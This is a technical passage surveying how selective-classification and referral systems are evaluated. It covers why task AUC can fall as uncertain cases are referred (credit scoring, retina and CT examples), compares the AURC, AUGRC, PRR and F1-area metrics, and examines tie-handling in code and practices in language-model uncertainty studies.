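The five positives at 0.45 were errors at the 0.5 threshold, but they ranked above every negative. Removing only those five would lower the AUC to 0.80, and removing the 20 negatives as well doesn't change it. The AUC falls because the positive at 0.05, a confident mistake, was one of ten positives and is now one of five, so it counts twice as much.

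Positives also fell from 10% of the cases to 6.7%, but a change in class balance does not by itself alter the AUC. The AUC fell because of which positives were removed. If the five had been a random half, it would have stayed at 0.90 on average. Class imbalance makes this problem more likely because a classifier that has seen few positives tends to give high scores to only a few of them. The cases near 0.5 are then near the top of its ranking, along with many of the other positives.

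Setting aside the 25 cases with the lowest scores instead reverses both results. This removes the positive at 0.05 and 24 of the negatives at 0.1. The classifier and its answers stay the same, but the AUC rises to 1 and accuracy drops slightly to 93.3%.

Accuracy and AUC can also diverge when no cases are referred. *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (2020) gives three versions of a test with 25 cases, three of them positive. The classifier makes two mistakes in each version, so its accuracy is always 92%. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.89 when one positive ranks below seven of the negatives, and to 0.79 when two do.

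### Choosing what to reject in order to raise AUC

In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) aim for a high AUC on the accepted cases. Their main application is credit scoring, where a lender cares about how a classifier ranks borrowers. They therefore work out which removals raise the AUC.

The idea is easiest to see if the AUC is written as an average. Each positive outranks some share of the negatives, and the AUC is the average of those shares. Removing a positive raises the average if its own share is below it. In the same way, removing a negative raises the AUC if the share of positives that outrank it is below the AUC. Pugnana and Ruggieri prove two slightly stricter conditions that are enough to guarantee a rise:

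- For a positive, its position counted from the lowest score must be at most the AUC times the number of negatives.
- For a negative, the share of positives ranked above it must be at most the AUC minus 1/(number of positives).

In the 100-case example, the first limit is 0.9 × 90 = 81. The positive at 0.05 is in position 1, so removing it raises the AUC. The positives at 0.45 are in positions 92 to 96, well over the limit, so removing them lowers the AUC, as described above. No negative meets the second condition, and removing any one leaves the AUC at exactly 0.90.

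The class of a new case is unknown when the system is in use, so Pugnana and Ruggieri look for a band of scores in which both conditions hold. Rejecting a case in this band helps whichever class it belongs to. Their algorithm, AUCROSS, estimates the two ends of the band from the training data, then rejects as many cases around its middle as the required coverage allows.

This band can be far from 0.5. In the GiveMe dataset, used to predict which borrowers will be in financial distress within two years, 6.7% of cases are positive. At an AUC of 0.861, the upper end of the band is at roughly the 80th percentile of scores. Rejecting by softmax confidence instead removes cases with scores near 0.5, which are much closer to the top when positives are this rare. The table compares the two rules. The classifier is LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, so these results are about the rejection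 rule and not neural networks in particular.

| Target share kept | Softmax: AUC | Softmax: accuracy | Softmax: positives among kept | AUCROSS: AUC | AUCROSS: accuracy | AUCROSS: positives among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.861 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 0.868 | 93.8% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 0.784 | 96.7% | 3.4% | 0.883 | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 0.738 | 98.0% | 2.1% | 0.904 | 93.9% | 6.7% |

As in the 100-case example, the softmax rule raises accuracy but lowers AUC. AUCROSS raises AUC and leaves accuracy about the same. At 75% coverage, its AUC was within 0.0005 of the best that any single rejection band could reach on the test data.

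Accuracy does not compare them fairly, because most of the gain in accuracy comes from having fewer positives left to miss. The test set has 37,500 borrowers, of whom about 2,500 are positive, and the softmax rule at 75% coverage keeps only about 600 of those positives. Calling every remaining borrower safe would be right 97.9% of the time, almost the same as the classifier's 98.0%. The fall in AUC matters to a lender who ranks borrowers by risk, because the classifier orders the remaining borrowers less well, but it matters much less to someone who acts on the yes-or-no answers and sends the removed borrowers to a reliable expert.

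Pugnana and Ruggieri associate the fall with unbalanced data, but their other datasets suggest that imbalance is only part of the cause. Adult, a set of US census records, has 24.6% positives, and UCICredit, a set of Taiwanese credit card accounts, has 22.1%. Between 99% and 75% target coverage, the softmax rule cut the share of positives by about a third on both. The AUC rose from 0.928 to 0.958 on Adult and fell from 0.772 to 0.695 on UCICredit. At 99% coverage, the classifier already ranked the Adult cases much better, so the positives it was confident about were probably near the top of the ranking. When a classifier ranks poorly, removing the cases with mid-range scores leaves a larger share of the remaining positives near the bottom.

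SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns during training which inputs to reject, shows an extreme form of the effect. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the task is to pick out cats, its accuracy rose from 95.2% to 98.6% as target coverage fell from 99% to 75%, but its AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.408, which is below chance. Only 1.5% of the images it kept were cats, so a system that never answered "cat" would have been 98.5% accurate on them.

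AUCROSS kept 94.5% of the same images when the target was 75%, and its AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.870. A simpler variant, which estimated the band on separate validation data, met the target and raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.921.

### The Indian retina photographs

The best-known example of a falling AUC curve is the RETINA benchmark's country shift. The table gives task AUC and accuracy on the Indian photographs for some of the twelve methods that Band and colleagues compared.

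| Method | AUC, none referred | AUC, 50% referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Radial | 90.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% | 71.8% | 81.5% | 85.9% |
| Mean-field | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
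| Rank-1 ensemble | 94.1% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |

Band and colleagues take the falling AUC as a sign of poor uncertainty estimates. They conclude that for most methods, referring cases by these estimates is no better than referring at random, and that using them "actively hurts model performance" on the Indian photographs. They also point out that the networks' higher AUC on these photographs before referral hides the problem.

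With half the photographs referred, AUC had fallen for nine of the twelve methods, but accuracy had risen for all twelve. The two measures diverged most clearly for the radial network, whose AUC fell by 24 points between no referral and 70% referral while its accuracy rose by 14.

Band and colleagues attribute the dip in AUC at high referral rates to networks referring confident, correct predictions once the uncertain cases are gone, rather than to poor uncertainty estimates. They add that the AUC rises again at the very end because, for many models, nearly all the remaining predictions are correct. This explanation is reasonable for the mean-field network, whose AUC slipped from 93.8% to 93.0%, but it fits Monte Carlo dropout much less well. That network's AUC had already fallen by almost seven points at 50% referral, when many of its errors had yet to be referred, and it was still wrong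 on 11.8% of the photographs left at 70%.

Band and colleagues also checked whether the different mix of disease grades in India was responsible for the failure. They repeated the tests on 10,000 photographs from the Indian set, chosen so that the five grades had the same proportions as in the American data. The task AUC with no referral went up, and the retention curves improved slightly. At high referral rates the curves were still far below the American ones, so the researchers attribute the failure to other differences, such as the cameras and the patients.

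The check is valid, but it balances the classes only before referral. Each network then refers diseased and healthy eyes at its own rates, so the classes may be very unbalanced again by 70% referral. As the 100-case example shows, AUC can also fall solely because of which cases are referred, and rebalancing the starting set does not prevent this.

### Confident false alarms

*Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) examined which Indian photographs the networks got wrong with confidence, using a vision transformer with Monte Carlo dropout, pretrained on unlabelled retina photographs. The network was usually uncertain when it missed disease, so referral caught those errors, but it was often confident when it wrongly reported disease in a healthy eye. It labelled some healthy eyes "diseased" with more confidence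 than it had in any of its correct "healthy" answers.

Even very strict referral leaves those false alarms in the retained data, while it removes correctly classified healthy eyes. The healthy eyes that remain are increasingly ones the network ranks among the diseased, so the AUC falls sharply. Srivastava and colleagues found the same pattern with a ResNet-50.

Split referral, the remedy they tested, ranks the photographs separately within each predicted class and refers the same share of each, so less confident "healthy" answers are no longer referred ahead of confident "diseased" ones. On the Indian photographs, this raised the average height of the AUC curve from 0.87 to 0.96 and that of the accuracy curve from 0.92 to 0.94, although the network's answers and probabilities were unchanged. A large part of the AUC's fall therefore came from comparing confidence across the two predicted classes,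 where it was on different scales, and the network's uncertainty was still useful within each class.

Srivastava and colleagues also improved both curves by training another network, with unlabeled Indian photographs, to ignore features that distinguish Indian from American photographs. The average heights of its two curves were 0.98 and 0.96. This improvement supports Band and colleagues' view that the original uncertainty estimates were poor.

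The problem also affects balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. Srivastava and colleagues used both measures when they repeated the comparison on chest X-rays from a different source than the training data. Each disease appeared in between 2% and 12% of these images. Split referral raised the average height of the balanced accuracy curve from 0.75 to 0.84, a bigger gain than the AUC curve's rise from 0.84 to 0.88. Any measure that gives the two classes equal weight will be strongly affected when one class has only a few cases left and many of them are misclassified.

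A system for detecting lung cancer in CT scans makes the opposite kind of confident mistake. In *A 3D Probabilistic Deep Learning System for Detection and Diagnosis* (2019), the AUC on the remaining patients rose to a maximum of 0.885 as more patients were referred, then fell. The paper attributes the fall to patients in whom the system's first stage had not found a visibly malignant nodule, sometimes because it had missed one, which left the second stage with nothing suspicious to assess. A cancer missed in this way is like the positive at 0.05 in the 100-case example, and it has more weight in the AUC as other patients with cancer are referred.

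### How much of the fall the AUC itself could cause

With 70% of the Indian photographs referred, Monte Carlo dropout misclassified about 104 of the 879 that remained, or about 12%. Random referral would have left about 116 errors, so the network's uncertainty was slightly better than random at finding its mistakes, but not enough to be much use. On the American photographs, the same method's error rate on the 30% it was most certain about was only 1.9%.

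The same 104 errors can occur with very different AUCs. The table gives two made-up mixes of healthy and diseased eyes among the 879 photographs. In both, every error is a healthy eye that the network classifies as diseased. These misclassified eyes have the same spread of scores as the diseased eyes, so the network correctly ranks half of the pairs that contain one of each.

| | Few healthy eyes left | Equal classes |
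|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes, all classified correctly | 729 | 439 |
| Healthy eyes, classified correctly | 46 | 336 |
| Healthy eyes, classified as diseased | 104 | 104 |
| Accuracy | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Task AUC | 65.3% | 88.2% |

The first mix reproduces both published figures. The second has the same number of errors and the same accuracy, but its AUC is 23 points higher. The published AUC falls 29 points in total, from 94.0% to 65.3%, so up to about four fifths of the fall could come from which correctly classified photographs remain. Because the mixes are invented, this indicates how large the effect can be but does not measure it. Srivastava and colleagues' findings make the first mix more plausible than the second.

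Band and colleagues were right that the uncertainty estimates were bad, and they had reason to worry about confident errors. The methods whose AUC held up were also among the most accurate after referral, so the AUC curves did separate good methods from bad ones. But Monte Carlo dropout's answers became slightly more accurate with referral, while its AUC fell from 94.0% to 65.3%, a drop that makes referral look seriously harmful.

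### Each method keeps its own cases

The retained-set AUCs of two methods are also hard to compare, because each is calculated only on the inputs that method retained. At 50% referral, the AUCs of 87.4% for Monte Carlo dropout and 93.8% for the mean-field network come from different sets of Indian photographs, which may have different shares of diseased eyes.

The worse filter can easily have the higher detection AUC. To see this, we can compare the earlier ranking with a second score's ranking of the same number of inputs.

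| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | O O O I O I I O I I | I O O O I O O I I I |
| Detection AUC, all inputs | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Left after setting aside five | I I O I I | O O I I I |
| OOD inputs left | 1 | 2 |
| Detection AUC, kept inputs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first score separates the two groups better and retains fewer OOD inputs, yet its retained-set AUC is 0.50, while the second score's is 1. The second score's five removals mistakenly included two ID inputs, and removing them eliminated all its wrongly ordered pairs.

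### Few cases at the left end

At the left end of a retention curve, where the system keeps little data, the AUC is computed from few inputs, and it is reliable only with enough examples of both classes. If only k positives remain, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by 1/k, which is 0.2 when k is five. Accuracy is usually steadier because it depends on the total number of cases.

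On the GiveMe data, Pugnana and Ruggieri estimated the sampling error by redrawing the test set 1,000 times. For the softmax rule, the standard deviation of the AUC rose from 0.004 at 99% target coverage to 0.010 at 75%, even with about 600 positives remaining. In the retina study, the margins over repeated training runs grew much faster. For the deep ensemble on Indian photographs, the AUC was 94.2 ± 0.2 with no referral and 67.4 ± 7.3 with 70% referred, while the margin for accuracy at 70% referral was only 1.2. A single rank-1 network's AUC of 75.1 ± 7.8 is therefore not convincingly better than the ensemble's.

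Small changes in the set-up can also change AUC a lot at high referral rates. Band and colleagues smoothed each photograph before training, and a slightly different strength of smoothing raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 0.674 to 0.822. Srivastava and colleagues ran a plain ResNet-50 on the Indian photographs and found that AUC fell from 0.91 at 50% referral to 0.82 at 70%. Band and colleagues had reported a much larger fall for the same kind of network, from 0.80 to 0.55.

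You cannot tell from the shape of a curve alone whether a drop at the left is noise or a real fault. *Uncertainty-Aware COVID-19 Detection from Imbalanced Sound Data* (2021) measured the uncertainty of each recording by how much the models in an ensemble disagreed. The AUC rose from 0.74 on all the recordings to 0.85 on the most certain quarter, then dropped under a stricter uncertainty limit. The paper attributes the drop to the small number of samples, whereas the lung cancer study attributed a similar drop to confident mistakes. Each explanation could be right for its own data, but telling them apart requires counting the cases in each class and looking at the errors. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) has only 917 images, which is partly why it reports its retention results for each division of the data as well as pooled.

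### A better classifier starts higher

A retention curve for task AUC starts with all the data retained, so its first value is the classifier's ordinary AUC. A more accurate classifier therefore tends to have a higher curve throughout, even if its uncertainty score is no better for choosing which inputs to refer. The American photographs from the retina study show how much this can matter.

| Method | AUC, none referred | AUC, 70% referred | Gain in points | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
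|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 97.4% | 6.0 | 70% |
| Plain network | 87.4% | 94.9% | 7.5 | 60% |
| Mean-field | 83.3% | 88.2% | 4.9 | 29% |

Monte Carlo dropout finishes 9.2 points above the mean-field network, but it was already 8.1 points ahead before either referred any photographs. The plain network gains the most points of the three but finishes second. Monte Carlo dropout leads again when the methods are compared by how much of the remaining gap each closed. The ranking therefore depends on the comparison used, and the height of the curve alone doesn't distinguish a good uncertainty score from a good classifier.

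## Reducing a retention curve to one number

A retention curve shows the full trade-off between keeping inputs and making errors, but a study that tests a dozen scores on six datasets produces dozens of overlapping curves, which are hard to compare. Most papers therefore report the area under each curve. This area is an average over all retention fractions, so its meaning depends on which quantity the curve plots. The two main quantities count the same errors but divide them by different totals.

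### Selective risk and generalised risk

Suppose a system keeps k of N inputs and the network gets m of those k wrong.

- Selective risk is m/k, the share of errors among the kept inputs.
- Generalised risk is m/N, the same errors as a share of all inputs.

If a clinic's system keeps 500 of 1,000 photographs and gets 10 of those 500 wrong, the selective risk is 2% (10/500) and the generalised risk is 1% (10/1,000).

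The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk as k goes from 1 to N. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the same average for generalised risk. Lower is better for both. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC as a replacement for AURC. The generalised risk-coverage curve corresponds to the earlier error-retention curve of Malinin and colleagues.

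AURC is 0.27 for the ten-input ranking O O O I O I I O I I, in which every O is an error. An ideal ranking would give 0.18, and a random one would give 0.50 on average.

### What one confident error costs

Rank the inputs from most to least certain, so that the input at rank 1 is the last one the system would set aside. An error at rank t is among the kept inputs whenever k is at least t. At each of those points it adds 1/k to the selective risk, so its total contribution to AURC is

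(1/N) × [1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N].

The same error adds 1/N to the generalised risk at each of N − t + 1 points, so it contributes (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC. (Traub and colleagues mistakenly print N − t − 1 in their appendix.) The table gives both contributions for a test with 1,000 inputs.

| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
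| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An error on the most certain input adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500. For AUGRC, the ratio is about two. AURC is most sensitive to rank at the very top of the ranking. Moving an error from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers AURC by 0.001, while moving one from rank 500 to rank 501 lowers it by only 0.000002. Moving an error down one rank always lowers AUGRC by 0.000001.

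Because of this uneven weighting, a system can get a better AURC than another system that beats it in both accuracy and ranking. The table compares three made-up systems, each tested on ten inputs.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 5 and 6 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Failure AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.259 |
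| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.165 |

A and B have the same accuracy and the same failure AUC, but A's AURC is twice as high. C makes more errors than A and ranks them worse, yet its AURC is lower. C has lower selective risk than A only when the system keeps one, two or three inputs. They are equal at four, and A has lower risk from five upwards. C's AURC is still lower because A's selective risk starts at 100%, 50% and 33%, and those three points dominate the average.

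Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 predictions. They argue that selective risk is the right quantity for a fixed threshold, but that averaging it across thresholds makes little sense because each point excludes the inputs the system rejected at that threshold.

### AUGRC from accuracy and failure AUC

AUGRC depends on only two familiar quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2,

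where acc is the accuracy with every input kept. The formula comes from counting pairs. An error raises generalised risk at its own rank and at every less certain rank, so its contribution is the number of inputs below it. Some of those inputs are other errors, which gives the second term. The rest are correct answers that the error wrongly outranks, and 1 minus the failure AUC is the share of such pairs in the wrong order.

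With an accuracy of 0.9 and a failure AUC of 0.8, AUGRC is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01/2 = 0.023. Averaged over all retention fractions, 2.3% of all inputs are errors that the system accepts. For the same classifier, an ideal uncertainty score would give an AUGRC of 0.005 and a random one 0.05. AUGRC is also half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both errors, or one error and one correct answer with the error ranked as more certain.

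For the ten-input ranking, the formula gives 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.165, while averaging the ten generalised risks gives 0.19. The results differ because the formula applies to a curve drawn with straight lines between the points, starting from zero. The gap equals the error rate divided by 2N, so it is negligible when the test set is large.

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking quality in a fixed formula, so better ranking can offset lower accuracy. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.85 and a failure AUC of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.024, almost the same as the 0.023 above. In this example, ten points of failure AUC roughly make up for five points of accuracy. When several scores use the same network's answers, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and failure AUC always rank the scores in the same order and their agreement adds no evidence.

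Semantic shift raises the lowest achievable AUGRC, because every OOD input counts as an error. If half the inputs are OOD and the network classifies all the others correctly, AUGRC is 0.125 + 0.25 × (1 − detection AUC), so even a perfect detector gets 0.125. In Traub and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network, softmax confidence had an AUGRC of 0.005 on ordinary test images and 0.291 when the test also contained images of house numbers. These values can be compared only between methods tested on the same mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs.

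### Attempts to correct for accuracy

Researchers often want to know how good a score is regardless of the classifier it comes with. *Excess AURC* tries to provide this by subtracting the AURC of an ideal ranking. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) introduced it as its main performance measure. With an ideal ranking, selective risk stays at zero until the system has kept every correct answer. If e is the classifier's error rate, the ideal AURC in a large test is

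e + (1 − e) log(1 − e).

Subtracting this value does not remove the effect of accuracy. A random score has an average AURC equal to the error rate e, so its excess AURC is −(1 − e) log(1 − e), which is 0.095 for a classifier with 10% errors and 0.25 for one with 30%. A random score therefore looks much better on the more accurate classifier, even though it is equally useless on both.

Excess AUGRC also depends on accuracy, and is 0.045 and 0.105 for the same two random scores. But dividing it by acc × (1 − acc) gives exactly 1 minus the failure AUC. No division by a function of accuracy does this for excess AURC, because systems A and B have the same accuracy and failure AUC but excess AURCs of 0.27 and 0.12.

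Normalised AURC divides a score's excess AURC by that of a random score, so 0 is ideal and 1 is random. This puts different classifiers on a common scale, but for any one classifier it only shifts and rescales AURC, so confident errors keep the same relative weight. A's normalised AURC is 1.61, which appears far worse than random, and B's is 0.70.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is usually described separately, although it contains the same information. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the calculation:

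1. Sort the predictions by uncertainty.
2. Remove a growing share of the most uncertain ones and record the average quality of the rest.
3. Find the area under that curve for the score, for random removal and for an oracle that removes the worst predictions first.
4. Divide the score's gain over random by the oracle's gain over random.

A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is random, and a negative value is worse than random. If quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, average quality is 1 minus selective risk, and PRR over the whole curve is exactly 1 minus normalised AURC. This gives −0.61 for A and 0.30 for B. Using generalised risk in the same ratio would instead give 2 × failure AUC − 1, which is 0 for both systems.

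Malinin and colleagues proposed the F1-retention curve because error-retention curves can depend more on accuracy than on uncertainty. For example, by the AUGRC formula, the area for a classifier with 20% accuracy only falls from 0.40 with a random score to 0.32 with an ideal one.

The area under the F1 curve has a new problem, which comes from F1's penalty for setting aside good answers. Traub and colleagues derive the F1 area for an ideal ranking:

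2 × acc × [1 + log((1 + 1/acc)/4)].

With an ideal ranking, the area under the F1-retention curve rises with accuracy only up to an accuracy of about 0.56, where the area is 0.715. It then falls to 0.650 at an accuracy of 0.9 and to 0.614 for a perfect classifier. The perfect classifier scores lower because the area averages over all retention fractions, including those where the system has set aside half or more of its correct answers, although a perfect classifier should keep them all. Malinin and colleagues also report F1 at a retention fraction of 95%, which mostly avoids this problem because, with an ideal ranking, it falls only once accuracy exceeds 95%. For the main results in their 2022 extension of the benchmark, they used the area under the error-retention curve.

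The AUC-coverage area, which Traub and colleagues attribute to Pugnana and Ruggieri, replaces selective risk with the task AUC on the accepted inputs. This suits tasks such as credit scoring, where the order of the cases matters. But it works only with two classes, and the AUC it averages can fall even while the score is removing errors.

### How often the choice changes the ranking

Traub and colleagues tested whether replacing AURC with AUGRC changes how uncertainty scores rank. They used the benchmark built by Jaeger and colleagues, with six image datasets and 13 scores, including softmax confidence, entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and networks trained with an option to abstain. For each dataset, they drew 500 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the test set at its original size) and averaged each score's rank across them. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six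 datasets. The ranking under each measure was stable across the samples, so the random choice of test images probably does not explain the change.

They also used each measure to select some of the training settings on validation data, so the two rankings did not always compare the same networks. The rankings still differed when the settings were identical. On CIFAR-10, one score moved from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC. But ranks can exaggerate small gaps, and all 13 scores had AUGRCs between 0.0041 and 0.0056 on that dataset.

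The changes in rank show that the measures disagree, but not which is right. The best evidence on that comes from comparing two methods on CIFAR-10, a network trained to abstain on doubtful images and Monte Carlo dropout with predictive entropy. The abstaining network had higher accuracy and a better failure AUC, but Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC. Four confident errors, out of the abstaining network's 446 errors, caused the first four peaks in its selective risk. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

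The formulas show how a few images can have this effect. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at an error rate of 4.46% an ideal ranking has an AURC of about 0.0010. Moving one error to the top of the ranking roughly doubles that AURC, but raises the ideal AUGRC by only a tenth. If the image at the top is mislabelled, AURC rises by this much even though the network classified the image correctly.

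### The case for keeping AURC

AURC's heavy weight on confident errors suits someone who plans to automate only the most certain few per cent of cases, because an error among those cases is more serious than one at rank 500. AURC also averages selective risk, the quantity that most retention plots show, and many published results use it.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, put the measure on firmer statistical ground. They asked what AURC estimates when the test set is a sample from a larger population. They showed that it is the average loss with each input weighted by

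−log(1 − G),

where G is the share of the population on which the network is less certain. The weight is 0.69 for an input in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th. The weights average 1, so AURC is an ordinary error rate with its weight shifted towards confident predictions.

For a test set of n inputs, the usual calculation amounts to replacing each weight with a sum of fractions, 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + …, with more terms for more certain inputs. Sorting the inputs takes the most computation. Zhou and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate approaches the population value with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), slightly slower than for an ordinary average. They compared this estimate with SELE, a simpler lower bound that other researchers had proposed. On text reviews, SELE was too low, twice SELE was too high, and neither reliably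 improved with more data.

They then fine-tuned networks to minimise AURC directly. For a ResNet-18, this lowered AURC by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on CIFAR-100, compared with further training on the standard loss. Training on SELE did nearly as well, so the more exact estimate mattered less for training than for measurement. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) uses the same population formula and notes that the formula's weights resemble those of the inverse focal loss, a training loss that emphasises confident predictions.

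This work makes AURC easier to estimate and train on, but it does not resolve Traub and colleagues' objection. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1, and the largest weights are estimated least precisely. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, the most certain of 1,000 inputs has a weight of 7.5 with a typical error of 1.3, while one near the middle has a weight of 0.69 with a typical error of 0.03.

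Any area can also be a poor guide to performance at the retention fraction a system will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which measures missed cases in critical classes, describes a policy that does best when it keeps 50% to 70% of inputs but worse at 80%. The policy's area looks good, but it would be the wrong choice for a clinic that keeps 80%.

### Ties and missing end points

Two programs can compute different AURCs from the same predictions. One cause is tied scores, which are common because softmax confidence often rounds to exactly 1. If 100 of 1,000 inputs tie for the highest confidence and one of those 100 is misclassified, that error adds 0.0075 to AURC when the program ranks it first among the tied inputs and 0.0023 when it ranks it last.

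Jaeger and colleagues found this fault in an earlier implementation that treated each tied input as a separate decision. A second implementation did not end the curve properly. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are tied at the top, a system can't keep fewer than 100, so the curve stops at a retention fraction of 10%. The second implementation dropped the risk to zero there, which favoured methods with many ties. Jaeger and colleagues gave each tied group a single point and extended the last risk level to a retention fraction of zero.

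*ShiftGuard* instead averages over every possible order within a tied group. Suppose the group has g inputs and b errors, and t more certain inputs with a errors come before it. After j of the tied inputs, the expected selective risk is

(a + jb/g) / (t + j).

In the example, both remedies make the error's contribution 0.0033 whatever the order of the file.

Some widely available code still lacks such a step. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.risk_cov_curve*, part of a toolkit for language models, sorts inputs by uncertainty and leaves ties in their original order. If a file listed correct answers first, a score that was the same for every input would therefore look ideal.

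The handling of end points can also make code differ from its documentation. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.risk_coverage* includes an example with two correct answers followed by an error. The selective risks are 0, 0 and 1/3, so the documented formula, a plain average, gives 0.111. The code joins the points with straight lines, starts at a retention fraction of 1/3 and rescales the result, which gives 0.083. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but it could matter in a study with a few dozen cases.

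Pooling predictions can also change AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* splits its data into five parts and rescales confidence separately for each, so the same confidence value no longer means the same thing in every part. The AURC of the pooled predictions can therefore differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs.

### What language-model studies report

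Studies of language models in 2025 and 2026 often use PRR. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) makes it the main measure because normalising is supposed to make it robust to different shares of right and wrong answers. The paper gives PRR's range as 0 to 1, although PRR can go below 0 when an uncertainty score ranks answers worse than random. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports PRR alongside the failure AUC for detecting hallucinations, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) applies the same formula to the average quality of the answers kept.

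PRR has an advantage over failure AUC when answers can be partly right. Translations and summaries, for example, get a quality score, and failure AUC needs a cut-off to turn that score into "right" or "wrong". *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) gives this reason for using PRR. AURC and AUGRC can also take graded errors, so this is not a reason to prefer PRR to them.

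Papers differ in how much of the curve they include. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* stops after rejecting 50% of answers, on the grounds that rejecting more is rarely practical, following *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024). *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same limit for agents that carry out tasks in several steps. *ReDAct* (2026), which decides when a small model should hand over to a larger one, also stops at 50%, to keep heavy rejection from inflating quality. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match how common hallucinations are in each. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* uses the entire curve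 by default.

These choices change what PRR measures. If the curve stops at 50%, every error in the most certain half remains in the kept set throughout, so these errors all have the same weight. This removes the extreme penalty for an error at rank 1, but PRR then can't distinguish that error from one in the middle of the ranking. For the made-up systems above, stopping at 50% raises A's PRR from −0.61 to 0.29 and lowers B's from 0.30 to −0.33, reversing their order. Using only ten inputs exaggerates the effect, but PRR values computed with different limits are not comparable.

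AURC is also used for language models, with similar ambiguities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it with the same weights as Zhou and colleagues and assumes that no scores tie. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which deals with scientific questions, also reports the risk at 80% and 90% retention, so readers can check the area against these values.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) shows why a paper should state how much of the retention curve its AURC covers. It tried to reproduce a comparison of two signals of whether a model's reasoning was reliable. One was a yes-or-no flag that accepted 221 of 300 answers, and the other also ranked the 79 answers that the flag rejected. The original paper did not state whether its AURC covered the whole curve or stopped at the flag's retention fraction of 73.7%. Its reported ideal AURC of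 0.068 fits neither version, because at the paper's accuracy of 63.0% an ideal ranking would get about 0.08 over the whole curve and 0.01 over the shorter one. The reproduction computed both versions, averaging over 50 random orders of the tied answers. The original finding held under both versions for the model closest to the original set-up, but only on the shorter curve for a Llama model.

With the usual right-or-wrong loss, AURC also treats every error as equally serious. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *UtilityBench* that this counts a wrong medicine dose the same as a slip in a practice algebra problem. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer. The researchers had language models judge which errors would be worst, turned those judgements into a penalty for each question, and checked a selection against human opinions. Their measure,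 UtilityAUC, gives credit for correct answers and appropriate refusals, subtracts penalties for errors and needless refusals, and averages the total as the system keeps more of its responses.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but had a lower UtilityAUC (0.730 against 0.823). Unequal penalties only partly explain this. Gemini also declined 91.9% of the questions it should have declined, against 62.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main comparison used only the decision to answer or refuse as the score, so it is weak evidence of how well either model ranks its own answers. The objection about penalties also applies more to the loss function than to the area, because both AURC and AUGRC allow each error to have its own penalty.

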